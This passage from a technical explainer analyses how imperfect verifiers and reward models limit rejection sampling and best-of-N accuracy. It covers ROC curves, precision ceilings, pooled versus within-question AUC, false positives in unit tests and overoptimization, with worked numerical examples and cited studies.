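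Non-concave curves arise when some high scores are less trustworthy than lower ones. Suppose the reward model in the example gives its highest scores to polished answers that are often wrong. An even stricter threshold then accepts 8 correct and 16 incorrect responses, for an FPR of 0.02 and a TPR of 0.04. Raising γ from the strict threshold to this one would reduce precision from 0.71 to 0.33. Accepting a random half of the responses above the strict threshold would give the same FPR but accept 40 correct responses instead of 8.

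Coin flips can fill in every such dip. The best curve they can reach is the concave hull, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the original, as *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes. Recalibration reaches the same curve by merging neighbouring bands of scores wherever the higher band has the lower share of correct responses. Swapping those bands instead of merging them would do even better. The band just below the polished answers contains 72 correct and 16 incorrect responses, so a new score that ranked this band highest would have a TPR of 0.36 at an FPR of 0.02.

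Both repairs need enough labels to show that the dip is real. A curve from a few responses is jagged even when the underlying one is concave. In the example with ten responses, taking the concave hull raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88, but on so little data most of that gain could be luck. Real dips may well occur, though, since Dorner and colleagues found some non-concavity in a curve estimated from 1,000 responses to one GSM8K question, with a small Llama model as the judge. Such dips matter because they prove that more sampling never lowers best-of-N accuracy when the curve is concave, and this guarantee fails without concavity.

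### The corner with few false positives

The left edge of the curve is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on very few responses. Suppose someone measures the example's verifier on 100 incorrect responses. The strict threshold would accept about 4 of them, with a standard error of 2. If the true TPR is known, estimates within one standard error would put precision between 0.63 and 0.83. For the medium threshold, the same calculation gives a narrower range of 0.45 to 0.56.

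The problem becomes severe at an FPR of 0.1%, or one wrong acceptance in 1,000 incorrect responses. If 800 of the 1,000 responses in one of Dorner and colleagues' samples were incorrect, a single wrong acceptance would already put the estimated FPR at 0.125%. Even a larger test that finds no wrong acceptances among 1,000 incorrect responses isn't conclusive, since a verifier with a true FPR of 0.3% would produce this result 5% of the time.

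To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester who sees no wrong acceptances needs n incorrect responses such that

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 2,995. If the verifier wrongly accepts one response, the number rises to about 4,740. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 wrong acceptances, and so about 100,000 incorrect responses.

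These numbers include only incorrect responses, which become rarer as generators improve. To find 2,995 incorrect responses, a tester has to label about 3,740 responses at a base accuracy of 0.2 and about 60,000 at 0.95. An answer key makes this easy for grade-school maths, but for proofs an expert has to read every response.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for the opposite error, rejecting a valid proof. It sets thresholds with 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university maths competition. To show with 90% confidence that the verifier rejects no more than 5% of valid solutions, the threshold can reject at most one of the hundred. Even if it rejects none, 100 solutions can only show, at the same confidence, that the rejection rate is at most about 2.3%.

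All these calculations also assume independent responses. Wrong answers to the same question often share a mistake, so if the reward model accepts one, it will probably accept many others. Three thousand wrong answers to ten questions could establish the FPR on those ten questions but would be weak evidence of the FPR on new ones.

### One prompt or many

Dorner and colleagues define the ROC curve for a single prompt. Many evaluations instead pool the responses to all questions and draw one curve. The pooled AUC also compares correct responses to one question with incorrect responses to another, so it can be high partly because scores are higher on easy questions than on hard ones.

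Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two questions and ten responses to each. The responses to the first question all score 1, and nine are correct. The responses to the second all score 0, and only one is correct. Because every response to a given question has the same score, the AUC for each question is 0.5. When all twenty responses are pooled, the AUC is 0.9.

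Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUC as a weighted average:

AUC(pooled) = λ · AUC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUC(between),

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both responses answer the same question. In the two-question example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, and all of them are ties. The correct response wins 81 of the other 82 pairs, so the pooled AUC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.9. With more questions, λ shrinks. It is 1% for 100 questions with equal base accuracy and equally many responses. If a dataset has only one response per question, λ is zero, and the AUC contains no direct comparison between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

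Pooled AUC can be much higher than AUC within a single task or question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that was given each task's difficulty but no information about the agent's current attempt. Its AUC was 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured five models' confidence in their own answers to maths and science questions, using the models' token probabilities. One measure had an average AUC of 0.799 pooled but 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

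The gap was much smaller for a trained verifier that reads the response and judges whether it is correct. Neither of the scores above comes from such a verifier. Iyengar analysed a language model that estimates whether a software patch fixes a reported issue, using 22 patches for each of 492 issues. The AUC was 0.79 when patches from all issues were pooled and 0.75 within issues. The model's average score for an issue also correlated with the share of that issue's patches that worked (r = 0.59), so part of the pooled figure came from recognising easy issues. Still, the model kept most of its ability to separate good patches from bad ones when comparing patches for the same issue.

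Pooling can also make a reward model look worse than it is. In the earlier example of two questions with different score offsets, the AUC is 1 within each question. The pooled AUC is 0.75 because the right answer to the second question scores below the wrong answer to the first. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling groups of questions that differ in difficulty can change which of two methods ranks higher.

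The right curve depends on the decision. For choosing among several answers to one question, it is the within-prompt curve, because recognising that a question is easy doesn't help the verifier find the right answer. When one threshold decides which answers to show users across many questions, recognising hard questions does help, because the verifier can reject every answer to them. The pooled curve then gives the correct overall error rates, as long as the mix of questions stays the same.

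A single threshold can have different error rates on different questions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as verifiers in three domains. The models accepted a larger share of the correct responses on easier problems, while the FPR had no consistent relationship with difficulty. On hard problems, precision is therefore reduced by both the low base accuracy and the lower TPR. If 2% of responses are correct (π = 0.02) and the FPR is 0.2, precision is 0.08 with a TPR of 0.8 but only 0.05 with a TPR of 0.5.

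Iyengar found that ignoring differences in error rates between questions made forecasts too optimistic. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the system sampled 64 answers per question and picked one of those that LLM judges accepted. Using a majority vote of nine judge calls on each answer instead of a single call raised the share of correct selections by 4.8 percentage points. The predicted gain was 10.0 points with error rates pooled across questions and 4.6 points with each question's own rates.

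## Sampling until a response is accepted

The simplest way to use a verifier is to draw responses one at a time and return the first it accepts. Dorner and colleagues call this rejection sampling. Mukherjee and colleagues call it accept-if-correct, although the accepted response may be wrong. On a single question, its accuracy and expected number of draws depend only on the base accuracy π and the verifier's two error rates.

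### Expected draws and accuracy

Let a = π · TPR be the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted. The chance that the verifier accepts a draw, right or wrong, is then

s = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR,

which is the accepted share s from before. Let C be the expected number of draws. The first draw always costs one. With probability 1 − s the verifier rejects it, and the procedure is back where it started, with another C draws to expect. So C = 1 + (1 − s)C, which gives

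C = 1 / s = 1 / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

The returned response is a random member of the accept set, weighted by how often the generator writes it. Its chance of being correct is a/s, which is the verifier's precision. Multiplying out, Dorner and colleagues also write the accuracy as C · π · TPR. For the three example thresholds at a base accuracy of 0.2, the results are:

| Threshold | Chance of acceptance | Expected draws | Accuracy |
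|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Lenient | 0.59 | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 0.112 | 8.9 | 0.71 |
| Perfect verifier | 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 |

Quick acceptance is not evidence of a good verifier. Sampling takes more draws with a perfect verifier than with the lenient or medium threshold, because those two often accept a wrong answer early.

Some runs also take far more draws than the expected number. At the strict threshold, about 5% need more than 25. On a harder question with a base accuracy of 0.02, the same error rates give an average of 21 draws and an accuracy of only 0.17. If the generator never gets a question right, the procedure still stops, after 25 draws on average, and always returns a wrong answer.

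*Odds Law* (2026) puts the accuracy formula in terms of odds, the number of correct responses per incorrect one:

odds after acceptance = odds before × TPR / FPR.

The strict threshold has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.04 = 10, so it turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 2.5 to 1, or an accuracy of 0.71. The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula, so rejected responses use compute without making the accepted one any more likely to be correct.

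### A limited number of draws

In practice there is usually a limit N on the number of draws. The verifier rejects all N of them with probability (1 − s)^N, and otherwise the first accepted response is correct with probability a/s. If returning nothing counts as a failure, the chance of success is

S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula for a system that draws all N responses at once and returns a random one from those the verifier accepted. This is equivalent to drawing them one at a time and stopping at the first accepted response, since taking the first accepted response from a randomly ordered batch also selects randomly among the accepted ones. Drawing one at a time is slower but avoids the draws after the first acceptance.

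| Maximum draws | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Perfect verifier | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With one draw, every threshold does worse than no verifier, since the verifier can only reject an answer that might have been right. With more draws, the strict threshold overtakes the others, so the best threshold depends on the number of draws allowed.

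Mukherjee and colleagues analyse a batched version that never returns nothing. If the verifier rejects all N responses, the system returns one further response without checking it. The accuracy is then

π + (a/s − π) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

With the strict threshold and four checked draws, returning an unchecked fifth draw when all four are rejected raises accuracy from 0.27 to 0.39. However, users can then no longer assume that the verifier accepted the answer they receive.

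### The precision ceiling

At a fixed threshold, S_N never falls as N grows, but it levels off at a/s. Each draw multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − s, so the lenient threshold reaches its ceiling almost immediately and the strict one within a few dozen draws. Raising S_N above that ceiling requires a stricter threshold, which moves the verifier towards the bottom left of its ROC curve.

Suppose the curve starts at the origin with a finite slope, written T′(0). Very close to the origin the TPR is about T′(0) · FPR. Putting this into the precision formula, the FPR cancels, and accuracy tends to

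T′(0) · π / (T′(0) · π + 1 − π).

This is Proposition 2 of Dorner and colleagues. In the example, the curve is a straight line with slope 10 from the origin to the strict threshold, so the limit is 2 / (2 + 0.8) = 0.71, which the strict threshold already reaches.

High accuracy on hard questions requires a very large slope. Reaching an accuracy of 0.99 requires a slope of 396 when the base accuracy is 0.2, and 4,851 when it is 0.02.

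There is an exception if some threshold accepts some of the correct responses and no incorrect ones. The curve then starts above the origin, and accuracy reaches 1 with a finite average number of draws. For example, if that threshold accepts 5% of the correct responses and the base accuracy is 0.2, getting an accepted response takes 100 draws on average.

Other curves fall between these cases and become steeper without limit towards the origin. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres one and a half standard deviations apart. The AUC is 0.856, almost the same as the example's 0.854, but the accuracy of accepted responses has no ceiling below 1. A threshold that accepts 0.135% of the correct responses gives an accuracy of 0.99 and takes about 3,700 draws per answer. Whether a real reward model behaves like this depends on its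 highest scores, where there are few labelled responses to test it. An LLM judge that gives many answers full marks can't behave like this.

If two verifiers made independent mistakes, requiring both to accept would raise the ceiling, because each acceptance would multiply the odds that the answer is correct. Iyengar found that LLM judges' mistakes overlap too much to rely on this. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio of the correct-answer rate to the wrong-answer rate, which sets the ceiling on a question, fell slightly. A majority is more lenient than unanimity, so stricter combinations might still help. On the GPQA science questions, where the judges' mistakes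 overlapped less, the majority of nine did help.

### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

Accuracy at a large budget depends on the bottom left corner of the ROC curve, but the first gains come from the top right corner. With a very low threshold the verifier accepts almost everything, and C is close to 1. Raising the threshold a little removes the lowest-scoring responses. The gain depends on how many correct ones are among them, which is what the slope T′(1) at the top right corner measures. Dorner and colleagues show that the initial gain per additional expected draw is

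π(1 − π)(1 − T′(1)) / (1 − π + π · T′(1)).

If only incorrect responses get the lowest scores, T′(1) is 0 and the gain is π, the maximum. If the lowest-scoring responses are no worse than average, T′(1) is 1 and there is no gain. In the example, T′(1) is 0.1, and accuracy rises by 17.6 percentage points per extra draw up to the lenient threshold. It then rises by 12.4 points per draw up to the medium threshold and 3.7 points per draw up to the strict threshold, after which it stops rising. Their Proposition 1 gives the rate at any point on the curve and shows that accuracy never falls with more compute if the curve is concave.

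The shape of a verifier's curve near the top right corner does not determine its shape near the bottom left corner. Three verifiers can have identical curves from the medium threshold to the top right corner. The first is the example verifier. The second has a straight line from the origin to the medium threshold. The third accepts 60% of the correct responses before it accepts any incorrect one. All three curves are concave. The verifiers have the same accuracy with up to 3.1 expected draws, but with 8.3 expected draws their accuracies are 0.69, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively.

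Proposition 3 generalizes this. Suppose we know the accuracy for every expected amount of sampling up to some budget B. Without further assumptions, accuracy at larger budgets may tend to 0 or to 1. It tends to 0 if the highest scores belong only to wrong answers. If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall this way, but if it was still rising at B, it may either stay at its value there or rise to 1.

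The proposition shows only that this much divergence is possible, so typical verifiers may diverge less. It also assumes that the forecaster sees only accuracy at small budgets. Someone with labelled scores can estimate the bottom left corner directly, though little data falls there.

Forecasting is easier when the threshold stays fixed and only N grows, because a and s then determine the whole curve. Iyengar made forecasts from 32 labelled samples per task in two ways, by fitting a power law to the early results and by putting estimates of the error rates and the spread of difficulty into the success formula. With a simulated verifier on MATH and on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the power law was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points over budgets of up to 8,192 samples, and the formula by 1.9. The power law's error was large because it kept predicting growth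 after success had levelled off. The gap was much smaller with real CodeContests tests as the verifier, where the power law was off by 2.8 points and the formula by 2.1.

The safest option is to measure the curve of accuracy against budget at the budgets of interest. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) develops statistical guarantees for the whole curve in a setting where generating the answers takes more resources than labelling them.

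### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and judges. In the first experiments, they studied a few GSM8K questions individually, mostly the first ones that Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong, and drew and scored 1,000 responses to each. The generators were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the judges included Llama-3.2-3B and a much larger Llama 4 model. They used the scored responses to estimate each judge's ROC curve and predict the accuracy of resampling, then compared the predictions with simulated runs.

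The predictions fitted closely. On one question, one judge had a noticeable relative error, but the absolute error stayed below one percentage point. On another question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, accuracy at first rose along the same straight line for all judges, then diverged between judges as the thresholds became stricter. The ROC curves had the same flat shape at the top right and different slopes near the origin, as they must if the theory is correct.

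The simulated runs drew from the same 1,000 responses that supplied the ROC curves, so the error rates in the formula were exactly those of the simulation. The close fit therefore confirms the algebra and the code, but it doesn't show how well a curve estimated from one batch of responses predicts the accuracy on a fresh batch.

The second set of experiments covered the whole GSM8K test set and MATH500. Qwen3-1.7B generated the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged them, with the average of five marks as the score. The threshold was the same for every question. Sampling stopped after 25 draws, and a question with no accepted answer counted as wrong. On GSM8K, the two judges led to the same accuracy at small budgets but clearly different accuracy at larger ones. On both datasets, resampling also beat best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses, at the same average budget,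 although the difference disappeared at larger budgets.

These results extend the main conclusions beyond the theory, which covers only one question at a time. Across a whole dataset, a shared threshold divides compute unevenly between questions. Suppose half of the questions have a base accuracy of 0.5 and half 0.02, and the strict threshold has the same error rates on both. The easy questions take 4.5 draws on average, and their accepted responses have an accuracy of 0.91. The hard ones take 21 draws and reach only 0.17, so more than 80% of the compute goes to questions whose accepted responses are usually wrong.

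### False positives in code tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) described the ceiling earlier, for systems that sample programs until one passes its unit tests. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, while only 85% of a weak model's passing programs are right. The weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts, because passing the tests is the system's only evidence that a program is right. The paper made this argument against hopes at the time, raised by results on pass@N, that a weak model with enough attempts could match a strong one.

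To measure this, Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites for the same tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as ground truth. The verifier therefore has no false negatives, and only false positives matter. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. One program that was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

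Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. On both benchmarks, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests, which suggests that better tests would considerably raise the limit on what resampling can achieve.

Dorner and colleagues and Iyengar have since proved the ceiling for any verifier with fixed error rates. Iyengar also reports replicating the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives, but used a different ratio from Stroebl and colleagues. They measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar measured the FPR, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises with accuracy. On HumanEval+ it was 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The two trends can occur together.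 Suppose a weak model with an FPR of 1.5% is right 20% of the time, and a strong one with an FPR of 31% is right 90% of the time. The strong model's wrong programs pass twenty times as often, but it writes so few of them that 97% of its passing programs are right, compared with 94% for the weak model.

Because a fixed set of tests has only one pair of error rates, the ceiling for code tests holds until someone writes better tests. A reward model's error rates change with its threshold, so its ceiling depends on how steep its ROC curve becomes.

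#### Late acceptances

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, even though the draws on any one task are independent. Easy tasks soon produce a passing program and drop out, so late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks.

The earlier mixture of easy and hard questions shows how strong this effect can be. The verifier's error rates are the same on every draw, but answers that the strict threshold accepts on the first draw are right 78% of the time, compared with 49% for those accepted on the tenth and 24% for those accepted on the twentieth.

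The same pattern occurs in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier first accepted an answer, and had human experts check a sample of the accepted answers. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, and LLM judges that checked the same answers underestimated this share. Even when the FPR is low, many accepted answers are wrong if the acceptance rate is almost as low. For example, if a verifier with an FPR of 1% accepts only one in 50 answers to a very hard problem, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

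Late acceptances matter more when a wrong answer does harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and returning nothing a value of 0. They simulated up to 200 attempts per task in 1,000 random orders. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even with free compute. At high enough penalties, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks.

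If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one carries a penalty of c, an accepted answer with a chance q of being correct is worth q − c(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the cut-off is 0.5, so the best limit for the mixture of easy and hard questions is nine draws, because q falls to 0.49 on the tenth. With c = 4, the cut-off is 0.8, so even the first draw, with q at 0.78, isn't worth accepting.

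The best limit varied a lot between models. False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues had no explanation for the difference, and they didn't test verifiers with false negatives, such as tests written by a language model.

### Limiting the departure from the generator

Resampling makes every response in the accept set 1/s times as likely as it was under the generator, and users never see any other response. Mukherjee and colleagues ask how accurate a system can be if there is a limit on how far its outputs may depart from the generator's. They justify the limit by the concern that sampling from the generator might never produce the outputs of a policy too far from it.

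They measure how far the system departs from the generator by dividing the probability that the system returns a response by the probability that the generator writes it, then averaging this ratio over the system's own outputs. The average must not exceed a limit β. When β = 1, the system's output distribution must match the generator's.

#### Why plain resampling breaks a tight limit

With plain resampling, every returned response has the same ratio, 1/s, so the average is also 1/s. The procedure breaks the limit whenever β is below 1/s. The expected number of draws is also 1/s, which is 1.7, 3.1 and 8.9 for the three thresholds. A stricter verifier moves the distribution of returned responses further from the generator's, and the procedure does not adjust to β.

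A system can stay within the limit by sometimes returning a rejected response. One of the two methods that Mukherjee and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Draw a response, and return it if the verifier accepts it.
2. If the verifier rejects it, return it anyway with a fixed probability.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing until the verifier accepts a response.

The probability in the second step is set so that the average ratio equals β, or to zero if plain resampling already stays within the limit. For the medium threshold and β = 2, the probability is 0.31, which lowers the expected number of draws from 3.1 to 2.5 and accuracy from 0.50 to 0.41. The other method makes a similar random choice at every draw and has the same accuracy and expected number of draws. Both methods depend on s, which the user has to estimate. If the user assumes s = 1, both become plain resampling.

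At β = 2, plain resampling is the more accurate procedure because it breaks the limit. Its outputs are also responses the generator wrote, so the worry behind the limit hardly applies to them. The limit makes more sense for someone who has an independent reason to stay close to the generator, or who wants to compare methods at the same degree of departure from it.

#### Three regimes

Even with perfect knowledge of which responses are correct, the limit restricts accuracy. The best allowed system returns a correct response with probability

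m = π + √(π(1 − π)(β − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1, which it reaches at β = 1/π. To get from an accuracy of π to m, it has to replace at least a share m − π of the generator's responses. This share is the "transport cost" in the paper's title: optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible, and here each replaced response costs one unit.

A system with an imperfect verifier does the same with the accept set in place of the correct set. For the example thresholds, the accuracies are:

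| Limit β | Best allowed | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Mukherjee and colleagues study the gap between the best allowed accuracy and the system's accuracy. For the strict threshold, the gap passes through three regimes as β grows. In the transport regime, up to β = 5, both accuracies rise but the best allowed accuracy rises faster, so the gap widens to 0.43. In the policy improvement regime, between 5 and 8.9, the best allowed accuracy stays at 1 while the system's accuracy rises, so the gap shrinks to 0.29. In the saturation regime, above 8.9, the system has become plain resampling, and loosening the limit further has no effect.

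The middle regime brings an improvement only if the accept set is smaller than the correct set, as it is at the strict threshold. The medium threshold accepts 32% of responses, but only 20% are correct. It stops improving at β = 3.1, while the best allowed accuracy keeps rising until β = 5. The gap therefore widens throughout the middle regime, from 0.28 to 0.50.

In all three regimes, the gap has the form

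gap = (m − π) · (1 − αJ),

where J is Youden's J and α depends on π, s and β. If J is 0, the verifier is no better than chance and the system gains nothing over the generator. For a fixed accepted share s, the gap shrinks in a straight line as J grows. Between verifiers with different values of s, J is as poor a guide to the gap as it was to precision. In the saturation regime α is π/s, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for precision.

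#### Measured draws

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the theory on their single GSM8K question, averaging across 5,000 simulated runs. The curves for the Qwen3 models followed the three regimes. For Qwen3-1.7B, both of their methods levelled off at about 8 draws per answer with the imperfect verifier and about 6 with the ground truth.

This imperfect verifier was one of the hand-built accept sets and was made smaller than the correct set, so the two extra draws don't measure the effect of using a reward model. Since the expected number of draws is 1/s, about 6 draws means that roughly 17% of sampled responses were correct, and about 8 means that the imperfect verifier accepted roughly 12%. A hand-built accept set larger than the correct set would have needed fewer than 6 draws, but it would have included wrong answers.

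## Picking or training for the highest score

Resampling fixes the threshold and lets the number of draws vary. Best-of-N instead fixes the number of draws and needs no threshold γ, but it acts much like a threshold that rises with N. If a threshold accepts a share s of all responses, the highest of N scores reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The strict threshold in the running example accepts 11.2% of responses at a base accuracy of 0.2. The best of 6 responses reaches it about half the time, and the best of 32 reaches it 98% of the time.

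### Best-of-N accuracy from the ROC curve

Best-of-N fails when an incorrect response outscores all the others. Take any one of the N responses. It is incorrect with probability 1 − π. Suppose that a share F of all incorrect responses score higher than it does, and write T(F) for the TPR at that point on the ROC curve. Each of the other responses then scores lower with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)),

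and all N − 1 of them do so with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). For a random incorrect response, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so averaging over F gives an integral. Any of the N responses could be the wrong winner, which brings in a factor of N:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − π) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

This is Proposition 5 of Dorner and colleagues. With a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1 and the formula reduces to pass@N, or 1 − (1 − π)^N.

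For two draws, the integral depends on the curve only through its area:

accuracy = π² + 2π(1 − π) · AUC.

The higher-scoring of two responses is correct if both are correct, or if exactly one is and it outscores the other. In the example, this gives 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.854 = 0.313. For more draws, the integral is easy to evaluate because the example's curve is made of straight segments. The share of correct responses is therefore constant within each band of scores (71%, 38%, 11% and 2%, from the top band down), and the accuracy is the average of these shares, weighted by how often the highest-scoring response comes from each band. With eight draws, it comes from the top band 61% of the time and from the next one 34% of the time, for an accuracy of 0.57.

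| Draws per answer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Resampling, same average | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Perfect selection (pass@N) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

### Resampling against best-of-N

At an average of two draws, resampling reaches an accuracy of 0.36, compared with 0.31 for best-of-2. Best-of-2 draws a second response even when the first has an excellent score, and stops there even when both scores are poor. Resampling stops as soon as a response meets the threshold, so it can use the draws it saves on some runs to continue on others where the first responses score poorly. Dorner and colleagues prove that on a single question resampling is always at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave and the threshold makes the average number of draws equal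 to N.

A concave ROC curve is sufficient but not necessary for resampling to beat best-of-N. On one GSM8K question, resampling won consistently even though the judge's ROC curve was not concave everywhere. The requirement that both methods use the same average number of draws is more of an obstacle in practice, because the threshold that gives an average of, say, eight draws differs between questions and isn't known in advance. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of responses and can generate them all in parallel, which may explain why it is more common. Dorner and colleagues mention that Anthropic used best-of-N in the "high compute" mode of Claude 4.

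Resampling's advantage over best-of-N also disappears as the budget grows. With many draws, the best-of-N winner almost always comes from the top band, where 71% of responses are correct, so both methods end at the precision ceiling of 0.71. As with resampling, accuracy after a few draws doesn't reliably predict this limit. For any best-of-N curve with a limit below 1 and any chosen N, Dorner and colleagues construct two other scores whose curves match it as closely as desired up to N draws. With more draws, accuracy tends to 0 for one score and to 1 for the other.

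Mukherjee and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice, but they use the method names differently. They favor best-of-N when a system may depart far from its generator, and methods based on rejection sampling when the limit β on that departure is tight. Their best-of-N is the batched form of resampling described earlier, which ignores how high the accepted responses score, and their rejection sampling is the kind that sometimes returns a rejected response.

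Suppose the verifier is perfect and the base accuracy is 0.2. At β = 1.1, no allowed system can be more accurate than 0.33. Their best-of-N would reach 0.36 with two responses, which breaks the limit, so it can use only one response and its accuracy is 0.20. Their batched rejection sampling stays within the limit at any batch size and approaches 0.33. At β = 2, best-of-N can use four responses and reaches 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.60. From β = 5 upwards, it can use any number of responses. Their advice is therefore about which methods a limit permits, while the comparison by Dorner and colleagues has no such limit and counts only draws.

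### Why more samples can hurt

Picking responses with ever higher scores can eventually yield worse responses, an effect called overoptimization. The usual reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). When every response is either right or wrong, best-of-N accuracy can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave.

The earlier example has such a dip because the reward model overrates polished answers, only a third of which are correct. Best-of-N accuracy rises to 0.60 at 16 draws, then falls to 0.44 at 64 and 0.36 at 128, approaching 0.33 as the number of draws grows. Polished answers rarely appear in small batches, so a test that uses them would hardly reveal the problem.

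Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that the same thing can happen without any special group of bad answers. They treat best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few draws, the top score tends to come from whichever group has the higher average, but with many draws it depends on which group produces more extreme high scores.

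Suppose the scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and the scores of incorrect responses follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. There are four main cases.

| Higher mean | Larger spread | From one draw to two | With very many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Improves | Accuracy tends to 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Improves | Accuracy tends to 0 |
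| Incorrect | Correct | Worsens | Accuracy tends to 1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Worsens | Accuracy tends to 0 |

The dangerous case is a higher mean for correct responses with a larger spread for incorrect ones, because small trials look encouraging. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives the point where the incorrect responses catch up:

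n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

With a mean gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.3 for incorrect responses, n* is about 260. The exponent makes the formula very sensitive. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses were 1.2, n* would be about 270,000.

The ROC curve shows the same reversal. Its slope at any threshold is the density of correct responses at that score divided by the density of incorrect ones. If the mean score of incorrect responses is 0 in this example, the slope peaks at 2.7 at a score of about 2.4, falls to 1 at 4.6 and tends to zero beyond that. Because the slope is zero at the origin, precision also tends to zero as the threshold rises, so resampling with an extreme threshold fails too.

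Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, not the exact best N. The two can be far apart, partly because n* doesn't depend on the base accuracy. In this example, with a base accuracy of 0.2, numerically evaluating the best-of-N integral gives a maximum accuracy of about 0.38 at roughly 25 draws. Accuracy falls to 0.32 by 256 draws and 0.26 by 1,024, and by 10,000 it is lower than that of a single unfiltered response. Resampling with a fixed threshold of 2 reaches 0.39 with an average of 12 draws. Allowing more draws doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the threshold doesn't rise with the budget.

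### Do real scores behave this way?

Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of formal proof problems. They scored the responses with six reward models, four from the Skywork series and two others, and simulated best-of-N 1,000 times for each N.

They report average score statistics for three of the datasets, which makes 18 combinations with the six reward models. Correct responses had the higher mean in all 18, and incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16. The exceptions both involved Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B, for example:

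| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, incorrect | Variance, correct | Variance, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5.7 | 22 | 28 |
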